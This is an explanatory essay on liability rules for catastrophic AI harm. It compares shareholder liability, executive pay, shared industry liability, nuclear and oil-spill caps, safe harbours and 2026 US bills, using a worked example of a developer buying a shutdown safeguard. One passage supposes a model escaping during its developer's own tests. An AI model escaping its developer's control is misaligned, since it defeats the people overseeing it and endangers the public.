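In 1991 the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed ending limited liability for accidents and other civil wrongs. If a company couldn't pay its victims, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall in proportion to their holding. Someone with a millionth of the invented developer's shares would owe $450,000 after the $500 billion catastrophe. Investors would expect this and pay less for shares in a dangerous company, so its managers would see the full cost of the risk in the share price. The $100 million safeguard would save shareholders $250 million a year in expected damages.

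Older proposals made each shareholder liable for the whole debt, which would have forced investors to worry about how rich the other shareholders were. Proportional liability removes that problem because each shareholder owes only a portion of the debt that matches their stake. Hansmann and Kraakman also wanted to hold liable whoever owned the shares when managers first learned that large claims were likely, so that investors couldn't escape by selling afterwards.

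The law professor Joseph Grundfest replied that shares would move to people whom courts can't reach, such as foreign investors or funds with few assets, while rich investors could still bet on the company through other contracts. If he is right, the share price would hardly reflect the danger. California offers a partial test because its shareholders had proportional liability until 1931. The economist Mark Weinstein found no clear change in share prices when that liability ended. Proportional liability evidently didn't destroy the market for shares, but investors may not have taken it very seriously.

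US bank shareholders faced a milder rule, called double liability, which limited what each of them could lose. From 1863, if a national bank failed, its shareholders lost their investment and could also owe up to the face value of their shares. Many states had similar rules for their own banks. Receivers collected about half of what they demanded from shareholders.

Double liability seems to have reduced risk-taking by banks. Benjamin Esty found in 1998 that banks under stricter liability held fewer risky assets and were less likely to add more when they got into trouble. Richard Grossman found in 2001 that double liability reduced risk-taking in normal times but not during widespread financial distress. A later study by Felipe Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression, and found that banks with ordinary limited liability got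 into distress 29% more often than those with double liability. This result is more convincing because the states were neighbours, and it suggests that double liability helped even in a crisis.

Double liability lost political support in that crisis. It ruined some small shareholders and still left depositors with losses, and Congress replaced it with deposit insurance in the 1930s.

A modern version could tie each investor's liability to the money the company has raised. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, so double liability might add about $70 billion if victims collected half. With the company's own cash, victims would have roughly $190 billion to claim, enough to make the shutdown system worth buying. But many investors in a large AI company own it through funds and follow it much less closely than bank shareholders, who were often local people who knew the managers.

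### Executive pay

Executives make the decisions, so a government could also put their own money at risk. A rule might require the company to hold back part of their pay for ten years and cancel it after a serious accident. Without such a rule, executives can get rich before the losses occur. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers together took $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, the year both banks collapsed.

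Personal exposure appears to change behaviour. Peter Koudijs and colleagues studied bankers in New England in the 1860s and 1870s, when new laws protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors. Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more and lost more capital in the depression that followed.

The form of an executive's pay also matters. Suppose the invented developer owes an executive $100 million in deferred pay, and the executive ranks equally with the victims in bankruptcy. After a $500 billion disaster, the executive and the victims each collect about 10% of what they are owed, so the executive gets about $10 million. After a $100 billion disaster, the executive gets about $50 million. The executive therefore gains from limiting the damage, unlike shareholders, who lose everything in both cases.

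The deferred pay at stake is too small to give executives much reason to prevent rare catastrophes. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of only $100,000 a year, and a founder may hold shares worth billions. Deferred pay seems more useful for preventing ordinary incidents and for discouraging managers from hiding problems until they leave.

### Making rivals share the bill

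Friedman proposes that frontier developers jointly pay for a catastrophe when the developer that caused it can't. He models this "shared residual liability" on the guaranty associations in US states, through which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

This rule could raise far more money than any other in this section. The six companies compared in the previous section could together pay about $1.5 trillion, which is three times the cost of the $500 billion catastrophe but less than a tenth of the cost of a $16 trillion pandemic.

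Friedman also expects developers to watch one another. Suppose the invented developer has five equal rivals, and each rival would owe $90 billion if the developer caused its catastrophe. The $100 million safeguard saves the developer only $25 million a year, but it saves each rival $45 million, so any two rivals would gain by paying the remaining $75 million. Friedman thinks developers would also share safety techniques and might form mutual insurers that charge members according to their safety, as many large US law firms have done.

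But each rival would prefer the others to pay, and with more members each would have less at stake. The rivals would also need to inspect a competitor's models and security arrangements, which no developer will readily allow. A formula based on size would discourage growth more than carelessness, because a developer that added a safeguard without shrinking would owe the same share.

Evidence from insurance guaranty funds is mixed on whether such monitoring happens. Soon-Jae Lee and colleagues found in 1997 that shareholder-owned property insurers invested in riskier assets after states created the funds. Elijah Brewer and colleagues found in the same year that life insurers took more risk where taxpayers ultimately bore the cost of failures than where other insurers bore it. The second result supports Friedman, provided developers can't pass the cost to the public.

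Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that developers can agree on safety practices. They could use it to slow down together, which might reduce the danger from racing, but they could also use it to raise prices or set standards that only large companies can meet. New entrants would face a heavy burden in any case. A start-up with $100 million and a 1% share of a $450 billion shortfall would owe $4.5 billion. Exempting small developers from these payments would solve this, but it would also give companies a reason to put dangerous work in small firms.

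The plan need not make the developer that causes the harm less careful, as long as that developer loses everything before its rivals pay. Friedman worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of a major safety breakthrough, so he considers having rivals pay sooner. If they started paying after the hypothetical developer's first $20 billion, the $100 million safeguard would save it only $10 million a year. He would offset this weaker incentive with risk-based shares, or by making the developer repay its rivals over time.

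A single disaster could also bankrupt several developers. If OpenAI caused the $500 billion catastrophe, the others would have to pay the remaining $450 billion or so. A 30% share would cost Anthropic $135 billion, more than it could pay, and the other developers would have to cover the shortfall. The disaster might also cut AI revenue across the industry, leaving developers with less income to pay their shares. Companies with large businesses outside AI would end up guaranteeing the debts of companies that mainly develop AI. US nuclear operators already share accident costs in a similar way, but the amount owed for each reactor is capped, so one accident can't create an unlimited debt for the other operators.

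## Is uncapped liability better than a cap with compulsory cover?

Uncapped liability is better if the developer must carry the same insurance either way, but a high cap with compulsory cover can be better than uncapped liability without cover. Even under unlimited liability, an uninsured developer can pay only until its assets run out. A law that capped damages well above those assets and required the developer to insure up to the cap could put more money at stake.

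The table applies several rules to the invented developer, which has $50 billion and faces a 0.1% yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. The last column shows what the developer would save each year by buying the $100 million safeguard that halves that chance.

| Rule | Money available after the catastrophe | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | $50 billion | $25 million |
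| $200 billion cap, $150 billion of risk-priced cover | $200 billion | $100 million |
| No cap, $150 billion of risk-priced cover | $200 billion | $100 million |
| $200 billion cap, all insured at a flat premium | $200 billion | $0 |
| $20 billion cap, no insurance | $20 billion | $10 million |

The second and third rules give the same result, so the extra money comes from the insurance, not the cap. Under the fourth rule, victims collect just as much, but the developer has no financial reason to prevent the catastrophe.

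### How the United States covers nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the US nuclear industry owes the public after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must take on all liability to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

Each US nuclear plant site carries $500 million of private insurance, the most it can buy. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes up to $158 million per reactor towards the rest, whoever caused the accident. Payments for the 95 reactors in the scheme would raise up to $15 billion. With the insurance and a 5% surcharge, the total would be about $16.3 billion, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims might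 wait more than six years for all the money.

The private layer of nuclear insurance is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at $1.1 million. That is 0.22% of the policy limit, far below the 6% to 10% that insurers have suggested for AI catastrophes.

The shared payments greatly increase what victims can collect, but they cost the operator at fault very little. With no cap and no insurance, a company with one reactor and $2 billion in assets would lose the whole $2 billion if it caused a $16 billion accident. Under Price-Anderson, it would owe about $166 million, the same as the owner of any other reactor. It would pay about 1% of each additional dollar of damage in the shared layer and nothing above the cap. Apart from liability, the operator still has a strong reason to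 be careful, because a serious accident would probably destroy its reactor.

In theory, the payments also lead owners to watch one another. Friedman hopes shared liability would have the same effect among AI developers. But the expected payments are small. If each reactor had a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that used up the shared layer, the owner of one reactor would expect to pay about $150,000 a year for accidents at the other 94.

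Nuclear operators do police one another. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts how the industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once got a utility's top executives fired by taking its ignored warnings to the company's board and the regulator. But the industry founded the institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, four years after Congress introduced the shared payments. Trout attributes the institute's success to peer pressure, the threat of regulation and the fear that a single accident would make the public lose trust in every operator.

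### Is the nuclear cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for harm above it. Estimates of the subsidy vary more than thirtyfold. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year per reactor. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation, which cut the figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000.

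The estimates depend on the chance of a very large accident, which nobody knows. If a reactor has a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the harm above the cap averages about $840,000 a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the average is $8.4 million. These figures overstate what the cap is worth to an operator too poor to pay for that harm anyway.

The effect on safety is even harder to measure. No US accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance, and the most expensive, Three Mile Island, led to payments of about $71 million. Every large US reactor is under the cap, so researchers have no uncapped US reactors to compare them with.

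The Department of Energy (2023) argues that a related scheme for the contractors who run its nuclear sites supports safety. The government pays all of these contractors' damages, so their financial incentives to take care must come from elsewhere, such as fines for breaking safety rules. The department runs the scheme it is defending, and its claim provides little evidence about reactor owners.

### Unlimited liability and the Fukushima disaster

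Several countries set no limit on a nuclear operator's liability but require cover for only part of it. The table gives the rules for nuclear power plants, from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

| Country | Operator's liability | Required cover |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Unlimited | ¥120 billion (under $1 billion) |
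| Germany | Unlimited | €2.5 billion |
| Switzerland | Unlimited | €1.2 billion |
| Finland | Unlimited for damage in Finland | €1.2 billion |
| France | €700 million | €700 million |
| United States | About $16 billion | The same, mostly from other operators |

The United States caps nuclear liability, yet it guarantees victims far more money than the countries without a cap, because so many reactors share the cost. If just six AI developers shared a $200 billion layer of cover equally, each would owe about $33 billion.

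In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Tokyo Electric Power's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Under Japan's rule, TEPCO was liable without fault and without limit. The law has an exception for extraordinary natural disasters, but TEPCO did not use it against victims in court (Morita 2012, *Rescuing Victims and Rescuing TEPCO*).

TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had received ¥188.9 billion under indemnity contracts arranged before the Fukushima accident and about ¥11.55 trillion in grants from a state-backed fund. The contracts supplied only 1.6% of the total.

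TEPCO could not have paid such a sum itself. Morita reports that it had ¥14.8 trillion in assets on its books just after the accident. In a bankruptcy, it would have had to pay ¥4.8 trillion in pensions and bonds before paying victims. At book value, that would have left ¥10 trillion to split between the victims, who had claims of about ¥11.7 trillion, and other creditors, who were owed ¥8.3 trillion. Each would have received about half of what they were owed.

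The government bailed out TEPCO to keep it out of bankruptcy. Morita objects that this rescued the company's shareholders, banks and bondholders, and would have preferred that the government let TEPCO fail and pay the victims directly. Investors who expect a rescue have less reason to worry about safety, so bailouts can weaken the incentive to be safe even under unlimited liability.

Japan also made other nuclear operators contribute. In the year to March 2016, TEPCO and ten other companies paid ¥163 billion into the scheme, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *Who will pay for decommissioning the Fukushima reactors?* (2016). These shared payments resemble those in the United States, but Japan introduced them too late to affect how careful anyone was before the accident. Enerdata reports that TEPCO was also to pass part of its costs on to customers.

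Ramseyer (2012), in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, blames limited liability for the Fukushima disaster. Huge tsunamis had struck the same coast in 1896 and 1933. In his view, TEPCO built there anyway because it could never lose more than its net assets.

This fits the theory, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Onagawa nuclear plant was much closer to the earthquake's epicentre and survived. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had less than a third of TEPCO's market value and therefore less to lose.

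TEPCO's managers escaped liability too. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay ¥13 trillion in a shareholder lawsuit. A higher court overturned the order in 2025, finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami, as *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* recounts.

### Why the oil-spill cap did not hold

The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped an operator's liability for damages from an offshore well spill at $75 million, plus the full cost of cleanup. The most it required operators to show they could pay was $150 million. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig and killing 11 workers. BP eventually paid more than $60 billion, about 800 times the cap.

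Much of that money was never subject to the cap, which did not cover clean-up costs, fines or claims under state law. The cap also did not apply if the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule, and in 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent. By then the company had waived the cap. Under pressure from the White House, it had agreed within two months of the blowout to put $20 billion into a compensation fund.

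BP could afford to do this, and it wanted to keep operating in the United States. A driller with $100 million would have had far less to give up, and its victims would have collected little with or without the cap. The case suggests that a low cap may fail to protect a rich company after a disaster and that uncapped liability does little for victims when the company can't pay, but it doesn't show that caps are harmless.

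### Trout's case for capping AI liability

Trout's 2024 paper adapts the nuclear rules to frontier AI. The adapted rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure or the type of target, such as critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, and no one else would be liable to the victims.

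Trout would set the cap well above what developers can pay and require them to carry insurance. He believes that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that AI's benefits to society justify keeping premiums affordable. He also doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only lead them to scale back their activity.

Trout supports exclusive liability because it reduces lawsuits and limits how much insurers could lose in one event. If victims could sue the developer, its cloud provider and its customers, an insurer that covered all three might pay for the same disaster three times. With a single liable party, insurers can commit more money to that party's policy. In his 2025 paper, he again finds that exclusive or no-fault liability works best if the aim is for insurers to regulate developers.

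The argument about premiums is the weakest part of the case for a cap. An insurer pays no more than the policy limit, whether or not the law caps the developer's liability. Germany, for example, requires nuclear operators to carry €2.5 billion of cover even though their liability is unlimited. A cap would be necessary only if lawmakers required insurance for the whole loss.

A cap can still attract investors who fear losing everything. The Congressional Research Service describes liability limits as crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power in the 1950s. AI developers don't seem to need the same help, since they have already raised huge sums without a cap.

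The $200 billion figure is also a problem because it is ten times what Trout later estimated insurers could provide. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a layered scheme modelled on Price-Anderson for losses that private insurers can't absorb, but someone would still have to fund the upper layers.

However, a $200 billion cap is less than the net assets of each of the four large technology companies. With that cap, the $100 million safeguard would save Alphabet $100 million a year instead of about $205 million, so the company would only break even by buying it. Trout's own condition is that the cap should exceed what the developer can pay, which for Alphabet would mean more than $400 billion.

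His point about activity is also debatable. If a new product added $0.5 billion a year to the expected harm from catastrophes, the developer and its insurer would count only $0.2 billion of it under a $200 billion cap. A higher cap might indeed lead the developer to drop the product, but society would be better off without it unless its benefits exceeded the full $0.5 billion.

### Should only the developer be liable?

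The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from a group that campaigns on AI risk, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would make frontier developers strictly liable, with no cap on damages, for catastrophes such as those that kill at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any one of them.

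The bill's strict liability rule would not make customers liable, but the bill would leave existing claims against them in place. It would also cancel contracts that make customers reimburse a developer for damages under that rule. Trout's exclusive rule would protect everyone except the developer from victims' claims.

If only the developer can be liable, customers who could reduce the danger have less reason to do so. For example, a power company that lets an AI agent control part of the grid could have an engineer approve major changes, but it would have less reason to pay for one. The developer could require this check in its contract, but it would then have to monitor thousands of customers. Trout replies that customers can do less to prevent harm as AI systems become more autonomous. His reply is most convincing when a model escapes during the developer's own tests, because no customer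 is involved.

The institute's bill has a different gap in that it doesn't require insurance. For the invented developer, the result would match the first row of the table, where the safeguard saves only $25 million a year. Adding compulsory cover would raise that saving without requiring a cap.

Both proposals would also face disputes over which events count. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares AI with nuclear power and other cross-border risks, and finds that AI can cause a much wider variety of harm. A radiation leak has an obvious source, whereas an AI-assisted attack might involve a developer, a customer and victims in different countries. A foreign court also might not respect a US cap.

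### Rising and forfeitable caps

Liability "scales automatically with the risk", as the Institute for Law & AI puts it, but only up to any cap. A developer saves nothing in damages or premiums by reducing harm above that cap. Suppose the invented developer has a $200 billion cap and risk-priced cover for everything beyond its own assets. The shutdown system that reduces a catastrophe from $500 billion to $100 billion would save it $100 million a year. A weaker system that reduced the harm to $200 billion would save it nothing, although the public would gain $300 million a year.

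Raising a cap increases the losses for which a developer is liable. The US nuclear cap grows with inflation, the number of reactors and the insurance available, but the oil-spill cap was still at its 1990 level when BP's well blew out. Regular revision matters because early cost estimates can be badly wrong. Japan's government nearly doubled its estimate of the cost of Fukushima in 2016, from ¥11 trillion to ¥21.5 trillion, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022).

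Lawmakers could tie an AI developer's liability cap to its assets, so that the cap never fell below what the company could pay. They could also tie it to the computing power used in training. If a larger model raised the cap by $10 billion, a developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe would pay about $10 million more a year for cover. This would charge developers for building bigger models without rewarding them for making those models safer.

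A forfeitable cap, like BP's, disappears if the developer breaks certain rules. For a developer with $400 billion in assets and a $200 billion cap, losing the cap would raise what it pays after the $500 billion catastrophe from $200 billion to $400 billion. That extra cost averages $200 million a year, so the developer would spend up to that much to follow the rules. The invented developer would spend nothing to keep the same cap, because it has only $50 billion to lose with or without it.

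Forfeiture therefore works only if the cap is below the developer's assets, whereas Trout's argument depends on a cap above them. The wording of the rules also matters a great deal when developers can forfeit a low cap. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A careless developer could still meet both conditions.

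## Do safe harbours for compliant developers shift residual risk to the public?

A safe harbour shifts residual risk to the public if it frees a compliant developer from compensating victims. The required safeguards may make each use of the AI safer, but under such a safe harbour the public bears the remaining harm, and the developer gains nothing by reducing it further. Weaker protections leave more of the risk with the developer. The main federal proposals of 2026 mostly leave developers' liability in place, while a stalled Illinois bill would remove it for many catastrophes.

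### How much a safe harbour protects

Full immunity prevents victims from suing a compliant developer. Under a regulatory-compliance defence, they can sue, but the developer wins if it proves that it followed the rules. Four members of Congress proposed a similar protection for carmakers in August 2026. Their *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* would bar common-law claims that a company should have made a vehicle safer than federal standards require.

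A rebuttable presumption of due care gives developers weaker protection. The court assumes a compliant developer was careful, but a victim can still win by proving that it wasn't. The mildest protection removes only punitive damages, the extra money courts award to punish especially bad conduct, so the developer still compensates victims in full.

In the earlier deployment example, *s* deployments bring a benefit of 10*s* − *s*²/2, in millions of dollars, and a fully liable developer makes 2 deployments when each causes expected harm of 8. Suppose a safeguard cuts that harm to 5, and adopting it also ends the developer's liability. The developer now makes 10 deployments, the point at which one more would bring it no benefit. The total benefit and expected harm are both 50, so the net benefit falls from 2 to zero. Each deployment is safer, but total expected harm has risen from 16 to 50, and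 strangers bear all of it.

The table shows the result of the same safeguard under each kind of protection, assuming that victims who face a presumption of due care recover a fifth of their losses.

| Protection for a compliant developer | Share of harm it pays | Deployments | Total harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| No punitive damages | 100% | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |
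| Rebuttable presumption | 20% | 9 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Compliance defence or full immunity | 0% | 10 | 50 | 0 |

Removing punitive damages can also shift some risk to the public. If victims could prove only half their losses, compensation alone would cover half the harm, and punitive damages of the same amount would make the developer pay for the rest.

Immunity also removes a developer's reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a better safeguard would cut the harm per deployment from 5 to 2. An immune developer would make 10 deployments with or without the safeguard, so it would pay nothing for it, even though the safeguard would reduce harm to the public by 30. A fully liable developer would pay up to 19.5 for the same safeguard.

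A safe harbour looks better if the developer would otherwise escape most liability. With no liability and no safeguard, a developer would make 10 deployments that did 80 of harm, for a net loss of 30. Offering it immunity in return for the safeguard would reduce that loss to zero. But a regulator that can describe the safeguard can often require it without offering immunity. If the safeguard were required and the developer remained liable for half the harm, the net benefit would be 9.4.

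Immunity changes less under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful developer already avoids paying under negligence. It still gains certainty that a court won't later decide it should have done more.

### Why economists combine regulation with liability

A regulator usually has to write one standard for companies that pose different risks. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would prevent $40 million of expected harm a year at one developer and $4 million at each of three others, and the regulator can't tell which is which. Requiring it everywhere would cost $80 million and prevent only $52 million of harm, so the regulator leaves it out of the standard. If compliance were a complete defence, no developer would buy the safeguard. If developers were strictly liable, only the dangerous one would buy it, which is the best outcome.

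*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability with regulation can work better than using either alone. Liability alone fails when companies can't pay or victims don't sue, and regulation alone fails when the regulator knows too little about each company. When the two are combined, the best regulatory standard is lower than it would be without liability, because liability pushes the most dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires.

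Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson similarly concluded in 1990 that a regulatory minimum should be lower when liability also applies, but for a different reason. In their model, companies don't know how much care a court will demand under a negligence rule, so they may take too little care or too much. A regulatory minimum keeps them from taking too little.

The best theoretical argument for a safe harbour is that it can stop injurers from taking too much care. In Shavell's example from the first section, moderate care costs 3 and leaves expected harm of 10, while high care costs 6 and leaves 8. Suppose courts wrongly find an injurer that took moderate care negligent half the time, but never find one that took high care negligent. Moderate care then costs the injurer 8 on average, so it chooses high care, which is worse for society by 1. A safe harbour for moderate care would correct this. But if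 the rule-maker mistakenly protected injurers that took no care, they would take none, and society would be worse off by 2 than under moderate care.

Something like excessive caution has occurred in medicine. In the early 1990s, companies that supplied materials for implants faced large lawsuits over implants that other companies had made. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants then fell sharply compared with other medical devices. Congress protected most of these suppliers in 1998, but victims could still sue the companies that had designed and made the implants.

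Protection can also persuade developers to submit to outside checks that a government can't yet require. The quality of those checks is then very important. In the deployment example, the developer earns 50 with immunity and 12.5 without it, so the certificate is worth 37.5 to it whether or not the safeguard works. If a lenient certifier approved a safeguard that did nothing, the developer would still make 10 deployments, and society would lose 30.

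### What happened when approval protected manufacturers

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled that the approval barred his state-law claims against its maker. Patients can still sue if a company breaks the FDA's rules. The protection covers devices that went through full approval, which took the agency about 1,200 hours on average. Most devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the maker shows that its product is similar to one already on sale. The makers of these devices can generally still be sued.

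The ruling soon affected far more people. In 2007, Medtronic stopped selling a heart defibrillator wire because it could fracture. Doctors had already implanted it in about 250,000 patients. A federal judge cited *Riegel* in dismissing many of their lawsuits in 2009, and Medtronic settled for $268 million in 2010 while appeals were under way.

When patients can't recover such costs from the manufacturer, they, their insurers or taxpayers pay. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2017 that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, had spent about $1.5 billion on patients affected by seven recalled or failing heart devices. This shows how large the cost to the public can be, but not how much of it *Riegel* caused. It also doesn't show whether manufacturers became less careful. Simply comparing approved devices with those that took the easier route can't settle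 that either, because the FDA reserves full approval mainly for the riskiest devices.

Michigan gave drug makers an even clearer compliance defence. From 1996, people there generally couldn't sue over an FDA-approved drug unless the company had misled or bribed the agency. When Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to people who said its painkiller Vioxx had injured them, the law left Michigan patients with little chance of compensation. The state repealed the law in 2023.

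Shielding manufacturers from liability can reduce accidents if it leads potential victims to protect themselves. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that this reduced the chance of an accident by about 14%, because owners retired old planes and pilots took more care once they could no longer sue. Third parties harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack have much less control over the danger, so the same benefit seems unlikely for them.

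### Why vaccines are different

In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several US manufacturers out of the market and raised the vaccine's price from well under a dollar a dose to more than $11. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault fund for people injured by childhood vaccines. They must apply to the fund before they can sue, and in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court ruled that they can't sue over a vaccine's design at all. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion.

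The fund gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Victims receive money without having to prove fault, and vaccine buyers cover the cost. But the tax doesn't depend on how safe the vaccine is, so it has the same weakness as a flat insurance premium.

Vaccines have nevertheless remained very safe, partly because companies test them in large trials and the government watches for injuries afterwards. In 1999 the government's reporting system detected a bowel problem in babies who had received a new rotavirus vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine within about a year of its approval. Public monitoring can replace some of the incentive liability would provide, if the regulator can detect the harm.

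Vaccines also protect people who don't take them, so society has a reason to encourage more vaccination than the market would produce. More AI deployment may also benefit people who don't use it, but it can endanger them too. A safe harbour that encourages companies to supply more is therefore easier to defend for vaccines than for AI.

The compensation fund matters as much as the legal protection. A separate US programme for vaccines that the government orders in an emergency gives their makers even broader immunity, and it has paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims related to Covid-19. An AI safe harbour without any fund would leave victims even worse off.

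### Who would pay under the AI proposals?

US lawmakers have proposed several kinds of protection for developers. Some bills that critics call safe harbours protect only auditors. The table shows who would bear the harm a compliant developer causes.

| Proposal | Status | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, first version | Replaced in 2025 | Victims |
| California's SB 813, final version | Law since September 2026 | The developer, if victims win in court |
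| Federal RISE Act | Not passed | The professional who used the AI, or the client |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | Stalled since May 2026 | Victims, unless the developer was reckless or meant to cause harm |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | The developer, if victims win under state law |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Under revision | The developer, if victims win under state law |

SB 813 began as a plan for private organisations to certify AI systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. According to a summary by the legislation tracker LegiPlex, the immunity covered claims for personal injury and property damage if the certificate was valid when the injury happened.

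By May 2025 the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Lawmakers then rewrote it around a state commission and independent verification organisations, which check AI systems against state law or an advanced safety standard. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists it as becoming law on 9 September 2026.

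The final debate suggests that certification may still matter in court. BSA, a software industry group, complained in August 2026 that the bill gave weight in civil litigation to "identified standards" it did not define, and could lead people to expect voluntary audits in practice. A rule meant to reward certified developers can therefore also hurt uncertified ones, because a jury may ask why they skipped the audit. Weil describes a similar pilot in Connecticut, under which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

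Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their AI to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical information about the model and its known weaknesses, and would stay liable for recklessness or fraud. A patient harmed by an AI's mistake would have to sue the doctor instead, and might collect nothing if the doctor had good reason to trust the AI.

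SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, comes closest to full immunity for catastrophes. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A developer could qualify for protection by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements instead of publishing its own safety documents, according to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026.

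The bill would protect negligent developers but not reckless ones. It would matter most for companies that could otherwise pay damages. Under current law, the $100 million safeguard against catastrophe saves the hypothetical developer $25 million a year and would save Alphabet about $205 million. If the bill covered the catastrophe, both savings would fall to zero. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* notes that OpenAI had mostly opposed restrictive bills before it supported this one.

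### Federal bills that protect auditors

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed verification organisations, which would report on them at least every six months. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill had reached the House Energy and Commerce Committee but had not passed.

The bill's immunity protects the verifier. If a model the verifier assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. People who lost only property could not sue the verifier at all. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines.

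Developers would get no such immunity. The bill would override state laws that place new duties on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws that don't target AI developers, so ordinary negligence and product liability claims should survive. A state law that made only AI developers strictly liable would not fall under that exception, but it would probably survive too, because liability for harm is not one of the three areas the bill overrides.

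A good report from a verifier could still help a developer persuade a jury that it was careful. But passing the verifier's review would be a weak test of care, because the bill calls risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the deployment example, 9 deployments would pass because their benefit of 49.5 exceeds their harm of 45, even though 5 would be much better for society. A developer could also pass without adopting a cheap safeguard that would make the model far safer.

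The bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous. But Weil's objection to auditors whom developers choose and pay still applies, and immunity strengthens it, because the auditor would not be liable for a careless report.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October 2026, has weaker checks. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

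Anthropic's draft bill does not appear to protect developers from victims' claims. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the bill preserves state common law on liability. Mowshowitz objects mainly that the bill would override state safety laws without a strong federal standard in return. Hashim adds that it would stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. People could then seek compensation after a disaster but would find it harder to get a state court to prevent one. Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on state laws.

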